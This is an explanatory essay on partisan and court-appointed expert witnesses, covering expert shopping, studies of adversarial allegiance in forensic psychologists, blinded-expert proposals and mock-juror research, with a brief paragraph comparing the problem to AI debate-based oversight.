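# Partisan expert witnesses and court-appointed neutral experts

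## How courts get technical advice

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give an opinion because they have knowledge, from training or experience, that the court lacks. Courts need expert witnesses whenever a case depends on a technical fact, such as whether a drug harms unborn children or what a lost hand will cost a carpenter in wages. The fact-finder, which is either a jury or a judge sitting alone, must settle that fact but seldom has any training in the subject.

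Ordinary witnesses tell the court what they saw or heard. The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) distinguish them from experts by citing a Tennessee case, under which a lay witness with the right experience may testify that a stain looked like blood, but only a qualified expert may testify that bruising around the eyes points to an injured skull. In a car crash case, both sides must rely on the same few eyewitnesses, and federal law makes it a felony to pay them more than a small fixed fee and their expenses. An expert, as Gross (1991) points out in *Expert Evidence*, need have no connection with the case before a lawyer calls. The lawyer can choose almost any qualified practitioner and pay the going rate, but the fee must not depend on who wins. A 2021 survey by SEAK, a company that trains expert witnesses, put the median fee for testifying at $500 an hour.

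In an adversarial system, which the United States and Australia took over from England, each side's lawyers choose and pay their own expert, decide which documents she sees, prepare her to testify and question her in court. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines her to expose weaknesses. She is called a party-retained expert, and the expert the other side calls to answer her is the opposing expert. In a judge-led system, such as the German civil courts, the judge chooses the expert, sets the questions and receives the report, while the parties pay for it and may challenge the findings. Adversarial courts still hope for neutrality. In *Expert Witnesses*, a speech to experts, Neuberger (2014), then president of the UK Supreme Court, said that judges expect experts to be independent "even though they are paid by one of the parties".

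### One dispute, from the first telephone call to the verdict

Suppose a woman who has stripped old furniture for nine years develops kidney disease and sues the maker of the solvent she used. Nobody disputes that she is ill or that she breathed the vapour. The jury must decide whether the vapour caused the disease, but none of the jurors has ever read a toxicology paper.

Expert shopping means consulting several experts and presenting only the one whose opinion helps. Suppose a woman sues a company, claiming that its solvent damaged her kidneys. Her lawyer calls several toxicologists who think the evidence is thin, so he keeps calling others. This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. If one toxicologist in ten sincerely believes that the solvent damages kidneys, a lawyer who asks ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one who believes it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a lawyer who asks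 twenty has an 88% chance. The company's lawyer, with nine in ten on his side, can pick the best speaker. The jurors then hear one toxicologist on each side and cannot tell that the profession is divided nine to one.

In American practice, if a consultant never testifies, the other side usually has no right to learn what the consultant thought. Gross adds that a lawyer can hire an inconvenient expert simply to stop the opponent from using her. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Party Expert Evidence* (Deller, 2024) reports that English judges in the late 1990s complained, among other things, that party selection kept contrary and neutral opinions from the court.

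Each expert then works from a file a lawyer has put together. Suppose there are twelve studies of solvent workers, and nine found no excess of kidney disease. The woman's expert builds her report on the other three. The company's expert relies on the largest of the nine and barely mentions that it followed its workers for only four years. Neither expert is necessarily lying. Neuberger suspected that an expert starts with the answer the client hopes for and works backwards to justify it, much as scientists do with their own hypotheses. The rules of evidence can also keep jurors from seeing the data behind an expert's conclusion. Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may rely on otherwise inadmissible material if specialists in the field would reasonably do so, but the side calling her can show it to the jury only if its value in judging her opinion substantially outweighs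 the prejudice it might cause.

At trial, the company's lawyer cross-examines the woman's expert. If he does it well, the jury learns about the nine studies that her side had every reason to leave out. But the lawyer is not a toxicologist either, and he knows about the studies because his own expert told him. He will ask only the questions whose answers help his client, so a fact awkward for both sides may never come up. The witness may also have more practice at trials than he does. Gross found that in California civil jury trials of the mid-1980s, 42% of experts had testified in another such trial in the previous six months, while only 21% of the attorneys examining them had tried another in that time.

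The jurors then have to understand what they have heard. Both experts might agree, for example, that kidney disease strikes 10 in every 10,000 people who never use the solvent and 12 in every 10,000 who do, but one stresses that the rate rises by a fifth while the other calls the increase tiny. The woman must prove that the solvent more likely than not caused her illness. On these figures, ten of every twelve sick users would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that it caused hers is about one in six. A juror who misses that step may trust the expert who sounded surer. If the jury finds for her, its verdict will probably be only a line or two long, and nobody will be able to tell whether any mistake came from the choice of expert, the missing studies, a weak cross-examination or the arithmetic.

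Judges who sit without a jury write down their reasons, and Gross describes a case in which those reasons are unusually clear. In *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), the parents of a girl born with severe defects blamed a spermicide her mother had used. Judge Marvin Shoob heard two weeks of evidence in Georgia. He wrote that he had weighed each expert's training, consistency, demeanour and tone and, perhaps most important, the motives and biases behind each opinion. He found the family's main expert open and balanced. He gave little weight to Paul Stolley, a distinguished epidemiologist called by the company, partly because Stolley sounded less certain under cross-examination than he had before it. Shoob awarded $5.1 million, and an appeal court upheld the decision but reduced the award to just over $4.7 million.

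Gross calls the decision "absolutely wrong". Researchers had studied the question at length and found that mothers who used spermicides were no more likely than others to have babies with birth defects, and in 1983 a US Food and Drug Administration panel had concluded that manufacturers did not need to warn of any such risk. The experts who persuaded the judge included four pharmacists and no epidemiologist. The company's own experts did concede that the studies could not rule out a small increase in risk. Gross replies that failing to rule out an increase is far from proving one, and that even if there were a small increase, most of the defects among exposed babies would have some other cause, as with the solvent. One bad judgment does not condemn a whole procedure, and Gross does not claim that it does. Still, both sides had called experts, the lawyers had cross-examined them, and a conscientious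 judge had done what judges are supposed to do. He relied on the experts' tone, confidence and signs of prejudice, which were poor guides to epidemiology.

### The complaint and the defence

Lawyers had been complaining about experts for well over a century by then. Sir George Jessel, one of England's most senior judges, explained his distrust of them in *Lord Abinger v. Ashton* in the 1870s. He said that an expert is "employed and paid in the sense of gain", and that his mind, "however honest he may be", naturally favours his employer. Such witnesses, he said, come to regard themselves as "the paid agents of the person who employs them". Jessel also described expert shopping, in which a man who wants a high value put on his house consults ten valuers and uses the three who value it highest, while the buyer consults several and uses the three who value it lowest.

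Learned Hand, later a celebrated federal judge in New York, made a different objection in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. "[H]ow can the jury judge between two statements", he asked, when each rests on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own?" Jurors need an expert "just because they are incompetent for such a task". Saks (2023) treats this as the classic statement of the difficulty in *Expert Evidence*, a paper for American appeal judges. Hand thought that only a tribunal of people with the specialised experience could test the experts' claims. Courts had once come closer to this by choosing jurors who knew the trade in question or by summoning skilled people to advise the judge. Hand considered the newer practice of letting each party call its own experts "an anomaly fertile of much practical inconvenience".

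Jessel was concerned with whether payment distorts what experts say, and Hand with whether the listener ends up better informed. Two scrupulous toxicologists who honestly disagree would satisfy Jessel but still leave the jury unsure whom to believe. Two hired partisans might between them present every study and every weakness, and so teach the jury more than one neutral expert would.

The traditional defence of the adversarial system is that each side will expose the other's errors. Lord Mansfield held in 1782 that the reasoning of men of science "can only be answered by men of science". According to Dwyer, one principle of the evidence rules in nineteenth-century England was that oral cross-examination by the parties is the best test of whether evidence is reliable. Gross gives a modern version of the argument, in which the two sides have the strongest incentive to investigate a case thoroughly,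 so leaving the work to them should bring the most evidence before the court, including whatever one side would rather hide. He accepts this for eyewitnesses but rejects it for experts, because the parties pick experts from an enormous pool and the fact-finder cannot follow the subject. The defence also depends on the fact-finder recognising an error once the other side has exposed it, which *Wells* suggests is difficult.

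### What American judges screen and what they leave to the jury

American courts try to exclude the worst evidence before a jury hears it. From 1923, some of them followed *Frye v. United States*, which admitted a new scientific technique only if the relevant field generally accepted it. The test did not specify who counted as the field. Saks describes how this affected rulings on voiceprints, a method of identifying speakers from recordings. Judges always admitted the evidence if they consulted only voiceprint examiners, and always excluded it if they also listened to acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians.

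In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced that test in the federal courts. The families in the case blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers by deciding for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is reliable enough for a jury to hear. It suggested that they consider whether the theory can be tested or has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges were to evaluate the expert's methods, not the conclusions.

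The justices named three safeguards for evidence that passes this screen but remains doubtful: cross-examination, contrary evidence from the other side, and careful jury instructions on the burden of proof, meaning which side must prove the point and how firmly. They called these the traditional and appropriate means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Their statement expresses a belief about how juries work, which experimenters can test.

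Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the screening test. Since December 2023 the side offering an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder,
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

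The committee that drafts the rules added the words "more likely than not" because many judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's basis or method to the jury without first deciding whether the testimony qualified. The last condition also changed. The old wording, quoted in JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court’s “Gatekeeping” Responsibility*, required only that "the expert has reliably applied" the method. The judge must now check whether the opinion itself claims more than the method can support.

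According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, a party need only show that its expert's opinion is reliable, which is easier than showing that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both be allowed to testify. The committee also defends screening on the ground that jurors may be unable to judge an expert's methods or notice when a conclusion goes beyond what those methods support. This is hard to reconcile with relying on cross-examination, since the same jurors have to decide what it has shown. The judges who screen the experts are not much better placed. Christa Laser and colleagues found that about 7% of federal judges have an undergraduate degree in science or technology.

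Contrary evidence protects a jury only if someone presents it, and in most civil trials with expert witnesses, both sides call experts. Gross studied 529 civil jury trials held in California in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of them, and both sides called experts in 63%, or nearly three quarters of the trials that had any. In 57% of all the trials, the opposing experts came from the same general field. Gross and Kent Syverud later added trials from 1990–91, bringing the sample to nearly 900, and found that more than half of the experts were physicians. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports surveys of federal judges about their most recent civil trial with an expert. Both sides had called experts in 76% of those trials in 1991 and in 73% in 1998, when the average trial had 4.3 experts. Only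 about half of the judges replied in 1998, and all these numbers are now decades old, but the two sources agree closely. In roughly a quarter of civil trials with experts, the jury heard experts from only one side. Saks thinks this is worse than it looks when one side has easier access to a kind of expertise, because jurors who hear no disagreement may assume there is none.

Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. At a party's request or on the judge's own initiative, the judge may ask the parties why the court should not appoint an expert and whom they would nominate. The appointed expert reports any findings to both sides. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial, and either side or the judge may call the expert to testify, after which both sides may cross-examine. Under the provisions SEAK reprints, the parties in most civil cases pay the expert a reasonable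 fee in shares the judge sets, the judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert, and the parties may still call their own experts. FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* explains that the drafters had expert shopping in mind. Judges have rarely used the power. The drafters did not expect them to use it often, because they believed that the mere threat of a neutral expert would have a "sobering effect" on hired experts, a phrase Saks quotes.

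People who design oversight for AI systems also face Hand's problem, because someone may have to approve an AI system's answer on a matter she cannot check. One proposal, known as debate, has two AI advisers argue for opposing answers while she decides between them. Gross remarked in 1991 that patients choosing a treatment and members of Congress evaluating a weapons system also have to act on information they cannot fully understand, and that a solution found in one field might carry over to others. The designers need to answer Jessel's question, whether rewarding an adviser for winning distorts the advice, and Hand's, whether the person who hears both sides picks the right answer more often than she would have without the advisers.

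## Forensic psychologists told which side had hired them

Jessel claimed that payment biases even an honest expert towards the employer. This is hard to test in ordinary lawsuits, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. Researchers have made the most progress by studying an unusual type of American case. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, about twenty states allow a sex offender to be confined in a mental hospital after his prison sentence if he seems likely enough to reoffend. Forensic psychologists, who assess people for the courts, testify for both sides in these cases. They often score the offender on the same standard tests, so a researcher can subtract one side's score from the other's.

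One of these tests, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), has 20 items, such as lack of remorse and superficial charm. The psychologist reads the offender's records, interviews him and gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. Experts often treat a total of 30 or more out of 40 as indicating psychopathy. Another test, the Static-99, estimates the chance of a further sexual offence. It leaves less to judgement because it relies mainly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

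### Opposing scores in Texas trials

Daniel Murrie of the University of Virginia, Marcus Boccaccini of Sam Houston State University and two colleagues reviewed the records of all 43 trials that Texas had held under its law since 2000. In 23 of them, experts on both sides had reported a PCL-R score. The men in these trials averaged 25.9 points from the state's experts and 18.0 from the defence's. A single PCL-R score has a typical error of about three points, so two careful scorers should seldom differ by more than about six. In 14 of the 23 trials, the state's score was more than six points higher. The defence's score was higher in only four, and never by more than 4.5 points. Eight men reached 30 only on the state's score, and none reached it only on the defence's.

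In 19 other trials, only the state's expert reported a score. The defence's experts may have skipped the test because they agreed with the state's number, or because a second high number would have hurt their client. Even when the researchers assumed perfect agreement in all 19, the average gap was 4.3 points. The sample is small, and one psychologist supplied 12 of the defence's 23 scores. But DeMatteo, Edens and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Investigating the Role of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised in United States Case Law*, where prosecution experts' scores averaged 7 points higher than defence experts' scores.

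Opposing experts disagree in the direction that suits their clients, for at least three possible reasons. Lawyers may have picked experts whose opinions helped their case. The experts may already have held opinions that drew them to one side's work. Or they may have shifted their opinions towards their side after being hired, which is called adversarial allegiance and can happen without the expert noticing.

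### How large a gap shopping can produce

Suppose that no expert is biased and that honest PCL-R scores for one offender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of experts score within 3 points of the average. Each side consults five experts and calls the one whose score helps it most. On average, the highest of five scores will be 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest will be equally far below it. Selection alone would therefore produce an expected gap in court of 2 × 1.163 × 3, or about 7 points.

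| Experts each side consults | Distance of the most helpful score from the average, in standard deviations | Expected gap in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.564 | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 0.846 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 1.163 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 1.539 | 9.2 points |

Most of the benefit of shopping for an expert comes from the first few telephone calls. The gap also grows in proportion to the honest disagreement among experts, so shopping helps most on questions where they differ most.

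Seven points is close to the gap in the Texas trials, but only the defence there could shop for experts in quite this way. The state's expert had usually scored the man before prosecutors chose the case, as part of a routine screening of prisoners near release. If only the defence shops, choosing the most favourable of five experts produces a gap of 3.5 points, and a lawyer would have to consult more than a hundred to reach 7.8. But honest scores may vary by more than 3 points in practice. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe differences between evaluators that are unrelated to who hired them. Two of the busiest evaluators on contract to screen sex offenders differed by almost 10 points in their average scores. Researchers cannot separate this kind of variation from bias using the trial records.

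The rules of procedure make it hard to detect when a lawyer has shopped for an expert. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, imagines a chemist who keeps testing soil until she gets the result her client wants. If the other side finds out, it can have her evidence excluded under Rule 702. But a lawyer can get the result he wants by hiring a series of chemists to run one test each, and nothing in the federal rules forbids it. He must disclose the testifying chemist's name and report, but he can ordinarily withhold the others' opinions, and courts have not settled whether the other side may learn their names.

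Gelbach considers a test that wrongly reports contamination in 5% of clean samples and misses it in 25% of contaminated ones. If the soil is clean, a landowner who pays for 15 tests to prove contamination has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. If the soil is contaminated, the factory next door has a 58% chance of at least one false all-clear from only three tests. If both sides can afford to keep hiring experts until one supports them, each will always have a favorable expert, and the jury will learn nothing from the testimony.

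Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, suggested making lawyers disclose every expert they had approached, so that jurors could judge for themselves a party whose witness was its twentieth choice. Christopher Robertson, a law professor, argues in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that this would miss the usual way lawyers find favorable experts. A competent lawyer, he says, seldom picks experts at random. She knows from colleagues, advertisements and past verdicts what a given expert is likely to conclude, so she can get the opinion she wants on the first call. Among doctors who often testified in lawsuits over brain injuries at birth, only 21% divided their work anywhere near evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. A lawyer who hired one of the others could truthfully tell the jury that she had consulted no other expert.

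### Opinions formed before the lawyer calls

Experts can also choose which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed American forensic psychologists about the death penalty and asked whose requests they would accept in a capital case. She analysed the answers of 206 who practised where the penalty existed. Of these, 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would work for none of them. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, while nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The other 2% would work only for the court.

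The 18 psychologists who said they would turn down only the prosecution were the most strongly opposed to the death penalty. Their support averaged 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for any side. Those who would refuse all such work averaged 2.7, so their refusals make the remaining pool of experts slightly more favourable to the death penalty than the profession as a whole. This sorting is fairly mild, since two thirds of the psychologists said they would work for any side. Neal did not look at which cases they had taken, or test whether an expert's view of the death penalty alters her assessment of a defendant.

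### The experiment

To test whether experts' opinions shift toward a side after it hires them, researchers have to assign experts to sides at random. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about which side had hired them.

The researchers first offered experts around the United States two days of free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99. In return, the experts would come back a few weeks later to score offenders' files, earning $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training and all but ten returned. The researchers told the experts that a large legal case was under way and that the offenders faced long-term confinement.

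Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a retired attorney turned professor, who was in on the deception. He told half the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and he made remarks typical of a lawyer on that side. As defence counsel, he might say that his office tried to help courts understand that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He also hinted that there might be more paid work later, then left the experts to do their work.

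The files came from real cases, with the names removed. They contained police and court documents, victim and witness statements, prison disciplinary records and earlier psychological evaluations, and an interview transcript that the researchers had invented to fit the records. All 108 experts scored the same men, and only four guessed that the job was not genuine.

On each of the three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores that averaged about three points higher than the defence group's. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations (*d* = 0.85), which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Static-99 scores differed in the same direction but by less, as one would expect of a test that leaves less to judgement.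 The researchers had added a fourth man with very few psychopathic traits to see whether scores near the bottom of the scale would leave too little room for a gap, and to some extent they did.

A trial usually pits one expert against another, so the researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, and that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The 3% figure looks too low. If both scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the prosecution's score will be more than six points higher in about 8% of pairs by chance. If prosecution scores also run a modest three points higher on average, the share rises to 24%, which is not far from what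 the researchers saw.

Random assignment rules out lawyers shopping for favorable experts and experts choosing their side, so the gap must come from something that happened after the experts learned whom they were working for. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the lawyer's remarks, the sense of being on a team and the hint of future work, because they all came together. Both groups received the same fee, so the experiment did not test whether paid experts are less honest than unpaid ones. And since each expert worked for only one side, nobody can tell which individuals were swayed. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not all of them were.

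The three-point gap is less than half the gap in the Texas trials, but selection may not explain all of the rest. A real expert may work with the same lawyer for months, personally interview the offender and depend on the firm for her next case. These could sway her more than 15 minutes with a stranger would.

The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict their scores. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their results and asked who was most vulnerable to this sort of bias. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told the magazine. Experts in public jobs named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones and newcomers named veterans.

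### When the evidence leaves room

An expert with more freedom to interpret has more room to favour the side that hired them, and one experiment varied that freedom. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter (2016) asked 100 American specialists in how questioning distorts witnesses' memories to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl who might have been sexually abused. Half the specialists heard from the prosecution and half from the defence. Some read an interview full of leading questions, and others read a much better one. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises the results, but its title reverses the main one.

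When the interview was plainly bad, specialists on both sides planned to testify mostly about its faults. When it was better, those working for the prosecution shifted towards its strengths, but those working for the defence did not. McAuliff and Arter think this happened because people both look for evidence that fits what they already suspect and notice faults more readily than merits. Most real interviews are neither excellent nor dreadful, so the conditions that produced the bias are typical.

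The side that had approached the specialists did not significantly change how they rated the girl's accuracy or the quality of the interview, but it did change what they planned to talk about. They were also keener to testify when the evidence suited the side that was asking. This adds to the selection lawyers already make, because an expert who finds little to say for a client may decline.

Emphasis can matter a lot even when two experts agree on a number. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey by Boccaccini, Murrie and others, who asked 109 sex offender evaluators how they report scores on the revised Static-99. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to quote reoffending rates over five years and from ordinary groups of offenders, which make the risk look as small as possible,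 and to stress how uncertain the estimate was. These are all defensible choices. The survey did not assign anyone to a side, so the differences may come as much from evaluators choosing work that suits their existing views as from their views shifting towards the side that hires them.

### Asking experts to consider the alternatives

If experts favour the side that hired them without noticing, a stricter way of reasoning might reduce that bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tried one in Germany, where psychologists advise criminal courts on whether an alleged victim's statement is credible. The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how to make such assessments, and more than half were still studying. Each read a letter and a summary of a telephone call asking for an expert opinion. The request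 came from the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, the German term for a victim's own lawyer acting alongside the public prosecutor. The defence and the accessory prosecution each argued their own case, while the court mentioned points on both sides. All participants then read the same deliberately ambiguous file about the suspected sexual abuse of a child.

Half of the psychologists used a method that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table and marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations: that the abuse had happened, that the accusation was a deliberate lie, or that someone had influenced the alleged victim's account. They deleted any item that fitted all three equally well, because it could not help them choose. They were then to favour the explanation with the fewest items against it, regardless of how many supported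 it. The other half used the usual German method, which requires experts to consider alternative explanations but does not specify how.

Participants thought the allegations were unlikely to be credible, whoever had hired them. The six groups' average ratings ranged from 19 to 32 on a scale from 0 to 100. The two groups working for the defence gave the lowest ratings, but the differences between employers were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

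The groups did differ in the evidence they stressed. Each participant received a score from −1, if every item they named as most compelling helped the defence, to +1, if every item helped the accessory prosecution. All the groups leaned heavily towards the defence, as one might expect of people trained to rule out every other explanation before believing an accusation. But those working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the accessory prosecution. Those working for the court fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

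Heuer's method made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence. Of the 31 participants who used it for the defence, 26 named only evidence that helped the defence. This is discouraging but hardly conclusive, because Otzipka and Volbert could not find the 206 qualified participants they had planned for and might have missed a small benefit. The difference in emphasis was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). It may also be a response to one-sided letters, which would sway some readers even if nobody had hired them.

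Earlier attempts, which Otzipka and Volbert review, did no better. Sauerland and colleagues gave people acting as expert witnesses a letter from either the defence or the prosecution, and their opinions shifted towards that side. Neither telling them to weigh the information for and against the witness's reliability nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the effect. Arbiyah and colleagues thought the alternatives might have come too late, so they presented them before participants opened the file, but that did not help either. When they then tried to create the bias with the same letters, none appeared. Remedies are hard to test if researchers cannot reliably produce the bias. After pooling their two experiments, Arbiyah and colleagues found that considering alternatives changed judgements of guilt, but only slightly.

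### Experts who do not know who is paying

A blinded expert gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it, so loyalty to that side cannot bias her. Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed bringing this practice into American lawsuits as an alternative to court-appointed experts. Under his scheme, a party pays an intermediary, such as a scientific association. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert, perhaps at random from a list it has already checked, and passes on the questions and the fee. The expert writes her opinion. If the party likes it, she learns who her client is, and the other side can question her before trial as it would any other expert.

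Random selection is meant to stop lawyers from shopping for favorable experts and experts from sorting themselves by side, while blinding is meant to keep an expert's opinion from drifting toward the side that hired them. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which recommends the scheme to lawyers, notes that either party can start the process without telling the court or the opponent. Hiding the client's name is not enough, however, because if the client's lawyer assembles the file, the expert may guess who sent it or be swayed by what the lawyer chose to include.

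One objection is that a party can discard a blinded opinion it dislikes and hire an ordinary expert instead. Robertson allows this deliberately, because few lawyers would volunteer for a procedure that might give their opponent a strong witness. As a safeguard, a party that uses a blinded opinion must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question, so it can't commission ten and show the jury only one.

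In the solvent case, suppose that nine in ten toxicologists think the vapour harmless, and that each side asks for one blinded opinion and discards it if it is unfavourable. The woman has a 10% chance of getting an opinion she can use, and the company has a 90% chance. Only the company will have a blinded expert in 81% of such trials, and only the woman will in 1%. In the remaining 18%, both or neither will have one, and the jury must decide as it does now. So when only one side has a blinded expert, that expert agrees with most of the profession about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a single expert whom the court picked at random. Robertson counts this as an advantage over court appointment. It depends on both sides asking for an opinion, though, and a party who expects bad news need not ask. If most of the profession is mistaken, blinded experts will usually be mistaken too.

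Gelbach doubts that disclosure would stop a party from asking for a second blinded opinion after an unwelcome first one, because jurors might think an expert more likely to err in one direction, and the second opinion would then outweigh the first. Robertson answers that the first opinion is the best available predictor of the second, and that two blinded experts who contradict each other would persuade a jury less than one ordinary expert. Both agree that jurors who hear every blinded opinion would not be misled.

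Lawyers will use the scheme only if it helps them win, and it probably would. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. In some versions, one expert was blinded. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him and moved damages by more than $100,000. Starting from 46%, doubling the odds would raise the share finding negligence to about 63%, and halving them would cut it to about 30%.

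The researchers had written negligent care into the script, but a blinded expert moved jurors towards whichever side had called the expert, even when that was the defence, so the jurors were responding to the label. Their trust would be well placed only if blinded experts are right more often, which this experiment did not examine. Whether jurors can spot a biased expert without such a label is a separate question.

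Wong, Aharoni and colleagues did test accuracy in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (2015), a RAND Corporation study. They sent a problem with a known answer to members of nine scientific societies and received 580 usable replies, more than half of them from people who had served as expert witnesses. In the problem, software has identified a theft suspect as someone who used a certain stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building used it. The software correctly flags 99% of those who did and wrongly flags 11% of those who did not. Respondents had to say how likely it was that the suspect used the stairs. Of 1,000 people in the building, the software would flag 99 of the 100 who used the stairs and 99 of the 900 who did not, so the answer is 50%.

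Of the participants who answered without help, 88% were wrong. Before any help, answers were off by an average of 35 percentage points among participants told they were working for the prosecution, 33 among those told they were working for the defence, and 34 among those not told which side they were working for, so blinding gave no clear advantage.

This result should count for little against blinding. The participants filled in an online questionnaire about an invented case, and never met a lawyer or expected to testify. The measure was also poor at detecting partisanship, because it recorded how far an answer was from 50% and ignored the direction. A defence expert who said 10% and a prosecution expert who said 90% would both have scored 40, so an equal pull towards each employer would not have shown up. Wong and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison in which radiologists working for plaintiffs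 reported signs of asbestos exposure far more often than blinded radiologists did, though the plaintiffs had also chosen their radiologists.

The RAND team also tested whether experts do better when they know what their colleagues think. A panel of 12 researchers with doctorates had worked on the problem separately, exchanged their reasoning anonymously and agreed unanimously on 50%, the correct answer. Participants who answered first and then learned that all 12 had agreed on this figure could change their answers, but their average error fell only from 34 points to 28. Participants who had served as expert witnesses made larger errors than those who had not, by about six points.

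## Mock jurors and judges given flawed science

A hired expert's bias would do less harm if judges and jurors could tell sound research from unsound. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to help them do so. Psychologists have tested that belief since the 1990s, mostly on mock jurors, volunteers who follow an invented trial and give a verdict.

In most of these experiments, everyone gets the same trial except for the study that an expert relies on. Some people get a sound study, and others get one with a flaw that ought to make them trust it less. If the first group gives its study more weight than the second group does, the participants are showing sensitivity. The researchers can then add a safeguard, such as an opposing expert, and check whether the gap between the two groups widens.

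A safeguard may instead make people doubt every expert. The invented numbers below show why general doubt is no substitute for sensitivity. In this example, half of all experts rely on sound studies, and a juror is right if she believes a sound study or disbelieves a flawed one.

| | Jurors who believe a sound study | Jurors who believe a flawed study | Jurors who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60% | 60% | 50% |
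| Safeguard that spreads doubt | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Safeguard that creates sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 60% |

General doubt leads jurors to accept fewer flawed studies but also to reject more sound ones. It helps when most of the research is bad. If four studies in five were flawed, the doubting jurors would be right 53% of the time and the trusting ones 44%.

### What an opposing expert adds

In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the Court's belief about opposing experts. Members of the public read a summary of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence, based on research of either high or poor quality. Some participants read no other expert evidence, while others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the methods behind the defence expert's research or did not.

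Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence's research was sound and whether or not the prosecution's expert had discussed that research's methods. If opposing experts worked as the Court hoped, the criticism would have hurt the defence mainly when its research was poor. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, a review of research on juries, notes that these mock jurors did see some difference between the good research and the bad. The opposing expert did not make that difference clearer to them, but did make them more sceptical of both.

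This hurts the side with good evidence more. Careful work by a defendant's expert becomes less persuasive as soon as the prosecution finds an expert who disagrees, even if that expert finds no real mistake. Lawyers can usually find such an expert because they can shop around.

Levett looked for the reason in three further studies in her doctoral research, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005). The studies involved a sexual harassment trial, research on how easily adults can mislead child witnesses, and a murder trial. An ordinary opposing expert again made people doubt all the experts. Levett also tried improved versions of the testimony, which she thought promising but unproven.

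She and Kovera argued in 2009 that when jurors hear two experts disagree, they conclude that scientists in general have not accepted the research, and so they trust neither expert. Kovera summarises this explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a review of her own field.

Outside a courtroom, it would be reasonable to infer from a disagreement between two experts that their field is divided. If nine toxicologists in ten think a solvent is harmless, two chosen at random will disagree only 18% of the time, compared with 50% if the profession is evenly split. Jurors make the same inference in court, where it is unreliable because the lawyers choose experts who support their case.

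In one experiment, an opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive. Jones and Kovera (2015) had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration that took jurors through the flaws in the other expert's study one at a time and explained how each undermined that expert's conclusions. Kovera, who testifies about eyewitness mistakes, has since persuaded a judge to let her use slides in a real case. One experiment is weak evidence for a general remedy, but it suggests that jurors can follow criticism of a study if someone teaches it to them properly.

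### Which flaws jurors notice

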